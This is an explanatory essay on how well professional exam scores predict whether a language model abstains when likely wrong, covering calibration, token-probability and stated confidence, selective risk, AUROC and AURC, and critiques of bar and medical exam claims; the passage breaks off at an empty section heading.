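# How well exam scores predict whether a language model will abstain when it is likely to be wrong

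## Exam scores, confidence and abstention: the basic ideas

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to answer questions. Researchers often test these models on the examinations that license doctors and other professionals, and many of the models pass. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 115 of 119 questions right on a Polish specialty examination in gynecology and obstetrics. *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that this is well above the pass mark and above the average for physicians sitting the exam for the first time. Such a score counts right answers, but someone who relies on the model for advice also needs it to abstain when its answer would probably be wrong. A high score is not obviously evidence that it will.

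OpenAI's GPT-4o gets nearly expert-level grades on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), according to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and other models on the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. A physician wrote a short description of the organ, and two language models expanded it into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions in the style of the USMLE. The tested models averaged 64% without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians who answered a sample of 100 questions each scored 27%, about what guessing would yield, and said they had resorted to guessing.

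The models apparently did better by picking up shallow cues in how the questions and options were written. But the test gave nobody a way to decline. It counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so every model answered every question. The physicians recognised that they were guessing, but their 27% score doesn't show this. We also can't tell from the models' 64% whether anything in them marked the Glianorex as unfamiliar.

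### The main terms

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Where a test lets the model decline, a declined question counts as not correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses into right answers, errors and abstentions; accuracy records the right answers and lumps everything else together. (To say that a model "knows" something means here only that it reliably gives the right answer.)

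A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers can measure it from the probability the model gives to the words or option letter of its answer (token probability), or by asking the model how sure it is (stated confidence). *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* measured stated confidence by having six models each answer 2,000 medical questions as "an experienced physician" and give a confidence from 0 to 100. According to the token-probability study, language models typically state values between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five, perhaps because people express confidence that way in the text the models learned from.

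Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers. A model can have one without the other. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) contrasts an overconfident model, which is right 70% of the time but always 95% confident, with a well-calibrated model, which is right half the time and always 50% confident. Neither model has any discrimination, because its confidence is the same for every answer.

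People can also gain knowledge without improving their discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* describes a study by Kämmer and colleagues that followed medical students over ten semesters. The students' knowledge increased, but their discrimination did not change.

Abstention is declining to answer a question because the answer is likely to be wrong or because nobody could answer the question. The model, or the software around it, abstains when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions answered at that threshold, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

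Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used these measures to build image classifiers that could return "don't know". One of their networks had an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, and their procedure found a confidence threshold at which the network answered on 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that confidence only has to rank the images by how likely the network is to be right, and need not be a true probability.

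Calibrated abstention means answering when the probability of being right is above a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. The worse an error is compared with no answer, the higher the threshold should be.

### Abstention, ignorance and refusal

Ignorance is different from abstention, because a model can lack the answer to a question and still give one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A model can also abstain when it knows the answer.

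More knowledge doesn't necessarily make it easier for a model to decide when to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If that is right, partial knowledge makes abstention hard, and a model that does well on exams has a lot of partial knowledge.

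Chatbots also decline for reasons unrelated to whether they would be wrong. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be able to give the method correctly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the term for all of these cases and distinguishes three grounds for abstaining. These are the query, which may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know; the model's own knowledge; and human values, which include safety and privacy. Abstention in the narrower sense covers the first two and excludes refusals on safety or policy grounds. Ravikumar also separates the two kinds, because a score that combined them would confound a model's ability to recognize its own limits with its compliance with a safety policy. A cautious medical chatbot that refuses every question about lethal doses has lower coverage as a result, but those refusals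 are not evidence of whether its remaining answers are right.

The three grounds for declining seem less separate inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) searched two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for patterns of internal activity that control whether they decline. It found a pattern for each ground, and the patterns partly overlapped. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might therefore also change how often it admits ignorance, but two small models are weak evidence for a general claim.

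### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B each answer all 100 questions on the same exam, and each gets 85 right. Each model then withdraws the 20 answers in which it has the least confidence. Model A's withdrawn answers include all 15 of its errors. Model B's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, so its withdrawn answers are effectively a random sample and contain about three errors.

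| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when it answers everything | 85 | 85 |
| Answers given after abstaining | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, right | 80 | about 68 |
| Of these, wrong | 0 | about 12 |
| Right answers withheld | 5 | about 17 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 15 | about 3 |
| Selective risk | 0% | about 15% |

Coverage is 80% for both models. Abstaining removes every error A made, along with five right answers. For B, it removes three errors and 17 right answers, and the remaining answers are as unreliable as before. B's figures could vary by one or two by chance. A stricter threshold would not help B, because it would have to withdraw about 95 of its 100 answers, on average, to remove all 15 errors.

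The example also shows that A and B differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is not quite the same as calibration. B's confidence could vary between 80% and 90% with no relation to correctness, and B would still look close to calibrated, because about 85% of its answers are right in any group one picks. A could state 99% confidence for its 80 safe answers and 95% for the other 20, of which only a quarter are right. A would then be badly calibrated, but its confidence would rank its answers very well. A threshold of 97% would make A give the 80 safe answers and abstain on the other 20, but someone would first have to find out where to set it.

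Reporting how often a model abstains is of limited help. Ravikumar argues that leaderboards should publish the abstention rate, because a model with 0.85 accuracy and 5% abstention differs from one with 0.85 accuracy and 40% abstention. (The 0.85 must refer to questions attempted, since a model that answers only 60% of an exam cannot get 85% of it right.) But A and B have the same abstention rate, so telling them apart requires looking at which answers each model withheld, or at least how many correct answers each model still gave.

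Real models fall at various points between the two. GPT-4o looks much like model B on the Polish vascular surgery examination. It got 88 of 120 questions right and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* found that these ratings did not reliably predict which answers were correct. GPT-4o got four of the first ten questions wrong and gave all four wrong answers the top rating, while the only answer it rated lower was right. The study reports a test statistic of U = 1336. If this is the usual Mann–Whitney statistic comparing right and wrong answers, then the right answer has the higher rating in either 47% or 53% of pairs, depending on the direction of the comparison and with ties counted as half, where chance would give 50%.

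OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does much better. A preprint, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), tested it on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical exam questions that includes some with no right option and some with no knowable answer. Its accuracy was 84.9%, almost the same as that of models A and B. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had higher confidence in about 82% of pairs, compared with at least 94% for model A. GPT-5.5's confidence therefore helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its average confidence in wrong answers was still high.

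OpenAI reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for two models that were free to decline. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate over all the questions. If the two models would do about equally well when forced to answer, which the figures do not establish, then abstaining at random on half the questions should have cut GPT-5-thinking-mini's right answers to about 12%. It got 22% right, so its abstentions seem to have fallen mostly on questions it would have got wrong. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

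### What must hold for a score to predict abstention

An exam score predicts calibrated abstention only if the model has a usable signal of its own errors, it acts on that signal, and both of these remain true on other questions. None of these conditions is about accuracy. A model that scores 30% could meet all of them, and model B scores 85% without having the signal. The score could still be good evidence if models that score well tend to meet the conditions, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

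An overconfident model's confidence can still help identify the answers likely to be wrong. GPT models passed the German medical board examination and beat most students, and *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* concludes that they appear to have some latent representation of uncertainty along with a significant degree of overconfidence. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, raising the confidence required to answer offsets much of the effect of its overconfidence. The problem is worse for the smaller models in the token-probability study. They state roughly the same high confidence whether or not they are right, so no threshold on stated confidence can separate their right answers from their wrong ones, though another measure of confidence might.

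Acting on the signal is a further step, which psychologists measure separately in people. In *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, 78 students answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and then decided whether to submit the answer, with points at stake. A conventional exam collects only the answer, not the confidence rating or the decision whether to submit. In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 did not abstain even though it was allowed to, and its three conflicting dates were a sign that it was guessing.

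Software around a model can abstain when the model's answers to the same question disagree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. Making a model abstain more often is not hard. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* did so in two models by altering activity in their middle layers, but it checked only whether the models declined to answer, not whether their answers were correct. It therefore shows a way to control abstention, but not whether the models abstained on the questions they would have answered wrongly.

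The remaining condition is that all this also holds for questions unlike those on the exam. Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee their error rates with high probability, but the guarantee holds only if future images come from the same source as the images used to set the threshold. Patients' questions do not come from the same source as exam questions. For example, exam writers normally make sure that each question has a right option. On MetaMedQA, where some questions lack one, GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% of the cases where the right answer was missing and 56.2% of the questions that nobody could have answered, even though its confidence ranked its answers well overall.

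Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to abstain on some tasks helps it abstain on others. Wen and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on data containing refusals, regard abstention as a skill independent of the task. They also report that Feng and colleagues found that models trained in a similar way struggled to generalise across subject areas.

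## How exam scores are used as evidence of reliability

A model's exam score depends partly on how testers choose the questions, word the prompt, decide what counts as an answer, and pick the people to compare the model with. Most papers describe these choices, but headlines about the scores usually leave them out.

### How a model sits an exam

Many testers use ready-made question sets. MedQA contains questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including professional law and virology. Other testers use exam papers. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI took recent official past papers or bought practice exams.

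Scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* reports that, on questions for Step 1, the first of the three USMLE exams, ChatGPT got 44 of 100 right from AMBOSS, a question bank that medical students use, and 56 of 87 (64%) right from the National Board of Medical Examiners' free practice questions. Some tests are very small. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports 75% accuracy on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, based on 15 right answers to 20 sample questions. With so few questions, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 53% and 89%.

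The tester then has to get an answer from the model. For GPT-4's multiple-choice exams, OpenAI put worked examples before each question, had the model write an explanation, and took the option letter from the explanation. The company adjusted this procedure on one exam and then ran the model once on another. For translated versions of MMLU, it took the most probable letter, which is also the method used in the Glianorex test.

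Better prompts can raise a model's exam score. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer, and it got 70.9% right. With worked examples and a prompt that explained the task, it got 79.5%. That increase moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among people who passed the bar.

Sometimes a model doesn't choose an option. When OpenAI tested models that could not take images, it replaced each picture with a placeholder. On a statistics exam, these models often responded that the answer could not be determined without the graph. OpenAI lists this as a failure, and the response earned no point, but it was correct. A model that guessed instead would have had some chance of a point.

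In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) had physicians mark each of ChatGPT's responses as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. On the multiple-choice version of Step 1, ChatGPT got 55.8% right excluding indeterminate responses and 36.1% including them, which implies that about 35% of its responses were indeterminate. The pass mark is around 60%, so the first figure is close to passing, but the second, which is the model's accuracy, is far below it. The gap was much smaller on the other two exams, at 59.1% against 56.9% on Step 2CK and 61.3% against 55.7% on Step 3.

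### The claims of 2022 and 2023

In late 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that an OpenAI model older than GPT-4 could not pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam and trailed human candidates by about 17%. A few weeks later, Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the passing threshold on all three USMLE exams. They suggested that such models might help with medical education and potentially with clinical decisions.

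Kung and colleagues also thought that ChatGPT's errors came mainly from missing information and indecision, rather than from overcommitment to a wrong option. If so, users might be able to spot the errors. Their evidence is that ChatGPT's explanation agreed with its answer in 99.1% of right answers and 85.1% of wrong ones. Despite this difference, most wrong answers came with an explanation that supported them.

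In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, around the top 10% of candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. According to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), the researchers who ran the exam, from the legal technology company Casetext and a Stanford centre, called the result "a watershed moment." ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297 and noted that it beat even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. OpenAI did not infer reliability from these results, and its technical report warns that GPT-4 still makes up facts and is not fully reliable.

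Martínez found that OpenAI's report gave no source for the bar exam percentile, although it documented most of the others. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The reported 90th percentile roughly matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. Martínez therefore compared the same score with those of other groups. For first-time candidates, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores, assuming it was normal and using the official average and a spread inferred largely from New York's pass rate.

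| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of Martínez's paper gives 48th rather than 45th for the last group. Some of the fall in the last row is inevitable, because removing the people who failed lowers anyone's percentile. That row is still the right one for judging a claim that GPT-4 performs like a good lawyer.

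Martínez also checked the score itself and closely reproduced the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% right against 75.7% in the original. The essay score is more doubtful. The original graders had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they did not grade blind. They compared GPT-4's essays with published good answers whose own marks nobody knew. I doubt this changes whether GPT-4 passed, because its essays earned 140 points and the total would fall below 270, the most common pass mark, only if they were worth fewer than 112. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of smaller models on the bar exam, accepts it.

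In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) call medical exams the standard showcase for clinical language models. They say that models often pass by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the Polish specialty exam is one example. They add that people often offer such scores as evidence for clinical use.

### What a score means for a human candidate

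Licensing someone based on an exam score relies on a chain of three inferences, which testing specialists call a validity argument. The score has to reflect knowledge of the whole field, beyond the questions on the exam. People with more of that knowledge have to do better in practice. And people who score at the pass mark have to do well enough in practice to be licensed.

Canada has good evidence on whether exam scores predict how physicians practise. Medical students there take a written exam with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems, in which they make the critical decisions in a case. After at least a year of postgraduate training, they take a clinical skills exam, where they interview, examine and counsel people playing patients while physicians grade them. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 physicians who took the clinical exam between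 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec (*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, 2007).

Tamblyn and colleagues compared the exam scores of 3,424 physicians with later patient complaints against them. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints and regulators had upheld 696, or about three per 100 physicians per year. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 1.17 more upheld complaints per 100 physicians per year, a 38% higher rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). Scores on the clinical decision-making part of the written exam also predicted complaints, and communication scores still predicted them after the researchers adjusted for decision-making scores. The Medical Council of Canada (2009), which sets both exams, also reported on scores and later practice in the same physicians.

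The multiple-choice score was a weaker predictor of the problems patients complained about. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals*, in a summary of the study, that it correlated with complaints overall, but not with complaints about communication or quality of care, which made up over 80% of the upheld complaints. Poor measurement doesn't explain this, because the multiple-choice part was the best-measured part of the exams. Its reliability was 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for the communication score. Researchers usually test language models with multiple-choice questions too.

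This is only one study, and complaints are a rough measure of how good a doctor is. Nearly all the physicians had passed the exams, so any correlation looks weaker than it would if people who failed could also practise. I still think the study is decent evidence that licensing exams as a whole predict something about practice, and weaker evidence that multiple-choice questions alone do.

### Where the argument weakens for a model

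A high score is poor evidence of knowledge if the model has seen the questions before. OpenAI checked for this by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each exam question and searching GPT-4's training data for them. It found matches for none of the bar exam questions, 19% of those in a self-assessment test for physicians and 39% of those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. GPT-4 got 64% of the matched LSAT questions right and 84% of the others, so having seen questions in training does not seem to have raised that score. OpenAI concluded that it made little difference to scores across all the exams.

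The search could miss a slightly reworded question, and OpenAI did not check the data from later training. The search also left out the answers, so a match does not show that GPT-4 was trained on the solution. Using newer questions is a better safeguard. Kung and colleagues used questions released after ChatGPT's training data ended, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues included a Spanish residency exam held in January 2026, after all four of the tested models had been released. Researchers who use older questions often can't rule out that the models were trained on them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, for example, says it can make no guarantees about what was in its models' training data.

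Leaked questions would also distort evidence about abstention. If a model has memorised an answer, its high confidence in that answer is justified, but is weak evidence of how confident it would be on a question it has never seen.

The tests themselves also contain mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, unclear wording, or having no right option or several. The rate was above 10% in professional law and 57% in virology, where roughly a third of the questions had a wrong key. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 57% right on all the virology questions and ranked 16th. On the virology questions without errors, it got 93% right and ranked first.

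In most of the worst subjects, models did worse on the faulty questions, as expected. In professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better, and Gema and colleagues suggest that they may have memorised the published answers. That could be right for formal logic, where many of the published answers are wrong, but it is less convincing for law. Many law questions don't specify a jurisdiction, and a model that assumes the usual American rule could get the expected answer without having seen it.

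They found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 37% on all the human sexuality questions and 94% on those without errors, but bad questions probably explain little of that gap. Even if 57% of the questions were faulty, as in virology, and the model got all the faulty ones wrong, it would still have scored about 40% overall. Perhaps the original test counted refusals or unreadable responses as wrong answers.

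Ravikumar argues that mislabelled questions hide good abstention, because a model that declines to answer one scores the same as a model that repeats the labeller's mistake. I think the problem is worse, because the model that repeats the mistake gets the point and the model that declines gets nothing.

Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are near the maximum. Suppose a model answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, but 30 of the questions have the wrong key. About 77 answers will be marked wrong, of which about 28 are right. If the model is confident in those 28 answers, as it should be, it will look overconfident. Even with a perfect key, an exam provides the least evidence about abstention for the models with the highest scores, because they make few errors to study. Gemini 2.5 Pro made four on the Polish exam, which is too few to tell whether low confidence would have flagged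 its mistakes.

Even if a score reflects knowledge, inferring practical ability from it relies on evidence about people, and people who know more medicine have usually also spent more time learning to use it. A language model can have the knowledge without that experience. Martínez notes that the bar exam is closed-book for people, while a model that has absorbed a huge amount of text is in effect taking it open-book. The bar exam also covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is not what lawyers do at work. As the Glianorex test suggested, some of a score can also come from skill at multiple choice. Correct answers can also rest on bad reasoning. In the Spanish study, another language model judged that 13% to 38% of the models' correct answers rejected a wrong option on clinically unsound grounds.

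Human doctors are also subject to several safeguards besides the exam, none of which come with a model's exam score. The physicians in Tamblyn and colleagues' study had been to medical school and trained in practice before most of them took the clinical exam. Afterwards, regulators investigated every written complaint and could order more training or take away a licence. Supervisors presumably also notice when a junior doctor fails to ask for help with a case beyond their ability, and asking for help is close to what abstention means for a model.

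A licence also belongs to one person, while a model's name can cover several versions. OpenAI ran most of GPT-4's multiple-choice exams on a version from 1 March 2023, the written answers on one from 23 February, and a biology competition on one from December 2022. The differences may have been small, but it is not clear how much a score for one version should count as evidence about the next.

### What exams are good for

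Exams are still among the better tests we have of what a model knows. Professionals write them to cover a whole field, and the Canadian written exam ranges from surgery to psychiatry and preventive medicine. Everyone answers the same questions, so testers can compare models with each other and with people. Objective marking also makes the results easy to check. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly, but its essay score is still disputed. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was large against every comparison group. Among first-time candidates, for example, the result rose from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile.

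Low scores are more conclusive than high ones. A model that fails the bar exam with a sensible prompt and properly extracted answers lacks knowledge that every newly qualified lawyer has. A hospital or law firm can therefore reasonably use an exam to rule models out, although a low score does not show that a model abstains badly.

Exam scores may also fail to reflect changes that matter for abstention. Developers use post-training, which is all the training that follows next-word prediction, to shape how a model responds to people, including whether it admits to not knowing something. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice exam papers before and after post-training. The average score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, although scores on some exams rose or fell by ten points or more.

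## How calibration and selective answering are measured

Researchers need a confidence level for each answer and a way to compare those levels with the marks to measure what an exam score leaves out. There are several ways to do each, and the choice can determine whether a model looks reliable.

### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option letter can serve as the model's confidence.

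For *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) collected these probabilities from 14 chat models. They asked for only a letter, had the model pick the most probable token at every step, and searched the response for the first "A.", "B." and so on. If they found none, they set the confidence to zero and marked the response wrong. The method takes little extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but it only works if the developer releases them. OpenAI's interface supplied the probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but not the logits used to compute them.

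Most of the models were clearly overconfident by this measure. A token probability is how likely the model is to write something, which may differ from how likely it is to be right, and it varies with the set-up. Plaut and colleagues normalized token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, normalize over only the answer letters, so on a four-option question the chosen letter's probability is always at least 25%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) takes the token probability of the same answers in three contexts (bare, with the lead-in "Answer:" and with the lead-in "Guess:") and measures how much the results change.

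Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers, because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the logits of "True" and "False". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) does this with Qwen3-14B. The confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". This method requires running the model a second time and still requires access to its logits.

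### Stated confidence

Anyone who can prompt a model can ask how confident it is. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of asking. The simplest was to request an answer and a confidence together. The second was to request the answer first and the confidence in a separate step. The third was to request three candidate answers with a probability for each and keep the most probable, and the fourth combined this with the separate confidence step.

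On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, asking for three candidate answers greatly reduced overconfidence in all five models compared. Accuracy and how well confidence ranked the answers hardly changed. The wording of the request seems to have changed the stated confidence much more than it changed which answers got higher confidence.

The confidence levels that models state are usually too high. They also cluster at a few round values, so many answers have the same stated confidence and no threshold can separate them.

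### Agreement among repeated samples

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a tester can ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so its confidence would be low by this measure. The method needs no access to probabilities, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the method is also coarse. With five samples, the most common answer's share can only be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

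Measuring agreement between free-text answers also requires deciding which answers match. Terven and colleagues describe a method by Farquhar and colleagues that groups answers by meaning and computes how spread out they are across the groups. Terven and colleagues note that checking for agreement can miss errors the model makes consistently. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample and look certain.

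### Measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence matches accuracy. The tester sorts the n answers into groups by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and computes

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |aₖ − cₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k, aₖ is the share of them that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy are ten percentage points apart on average.

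The result depends on the number and width of the groups. Ten groups of equal width are common, but Yan and Guo use 15. If a model rarely states a confidence below 80%, most of the groups are nearly empty and their accuracies are mostly noise. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports a variant, ACE, that avoids this problem.

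ECE also needs a confidence between 0 and 1, but some methods produce uncertainty scores that are not on this scale. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) converts these scores by giving the least uncertain answer in the test a confidence of 1, the most uncertain a 0, and the rest values in proportion. This preserves the ranking of the answers, but the resulting ECE depends partly on the conversion, because the most uncertain answer gets a confidence of 0 even if every answer is right.

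*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero even when confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This is true of Ravikumar's model, which is right half the time and always 50% confident.

The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average squared gap between the confidence cᵢ in an answer and its mark yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

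Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and it measures how good the confidences are as probability forecasts. As Terven and colleagues point out, a better Brier score does not show that calibration has improved, because the score also reflects how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The two can be separated. If every answer in a group has the same confidence and a is the overall accuracy, then

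Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures calibration, much like ECE but with the gaps squared. The second term, resolution, measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. It has a minus sign because a larger spread is better, since it means that high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones, or at least at a different rate. The last term depends only on overall accuracy.

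### Measures of ranking

AUROC measures discrimination. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie as half a pair:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ tied pairs) / all pairs

GPT-5.5 ranked 82% of pairs correctly on MetaMedQA, which is an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it.

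AUROC doesn't show how many of the answers a user receives will be wrong. For that, testers use the risk-coverage curve. Put the answers in order of confidence and keep the top m. If eₘ of them are wrong, then

coverage = m/n  and  selective risk = eₘ/m

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every m gives the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots this curve for an image classifier that was wrong on about 29% of its test images. When the classifier answered only the half it was most confident in, it was wrong on about 6% of those. With a perfect confidence ranking, it could have answered about 71% of the images without an error.

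To reduce the curve to one number, they averaged selective risk over all levels of coverage:

AURC = (1/n) Σₘ eₘ/m,  for m = 1 to n

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage at random. Few users would do that. A clinic that wants answers to at least 80% of its questions has no interest in the selective risk at 10%, but AURC gives both the same weight. (Some papers report the area under the accuracy–rejection curve instead, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes is simply one minus AURC.)

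Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if any answers are wrong, because full coverage includes them. If r is the share of all answers that are wrong, the lowest possible AURC on a long test is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get excess AURC (E-AURC), which they meant to measure the ranking alone, so that results on different problems are comparable.

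### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences of 99%, 98% and so on down to 90%, and gets seven right. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs.

If the errors are at ranks 8, 9 and 10, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs, so AUROC is 1. Selective risk is zero for the first seven answers and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. These add up to 0.647, and dividing by ten gives an AURC of about 0.065. No ranking with three errors has a lower AURC, so E-AURC is zero.

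If the errors are at ranks 1, 5 and 9, no right answers rank above the first error, three rank above the second and six rank above the third. The right answer therefore ranks higher in nine of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.43. Selective risk starts at 1, because the most confident answer is wrong, and continues 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 3/10. The average is 0.40.

The table also includes a case with the errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Three right answers rank above each error, which again makes nine pairs.

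| Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 0.43 | 0.399 | 0.334 | 0.245 | 0.274 |

ECE is the same in all three rows because every confidence falls in the group from 90% to 100%, where the average confidence is 94.5% and the accuracy is 70%. ECE alone therefore can't distinguish a model whose errors are easy to filter out from one that is most confident when it is wrong. The Brier score also differs only slightly between them.

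The last two rows have the same AUROC but very different AURC. An error at rank 1 is included at every level of coverage and raises the error rate most when coverage is low. It adds 0.29 to AURC, while an error at rank 10 adds 0.01. Random ordering would give an average AURC of 0.30, so the model with errors in the middle is better than random by AURC but worse by AUROC. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, between two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. When the curves cross, as they do here, AUROC and AURC can rank the models differently.

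### Measures that improve with accuracy alone

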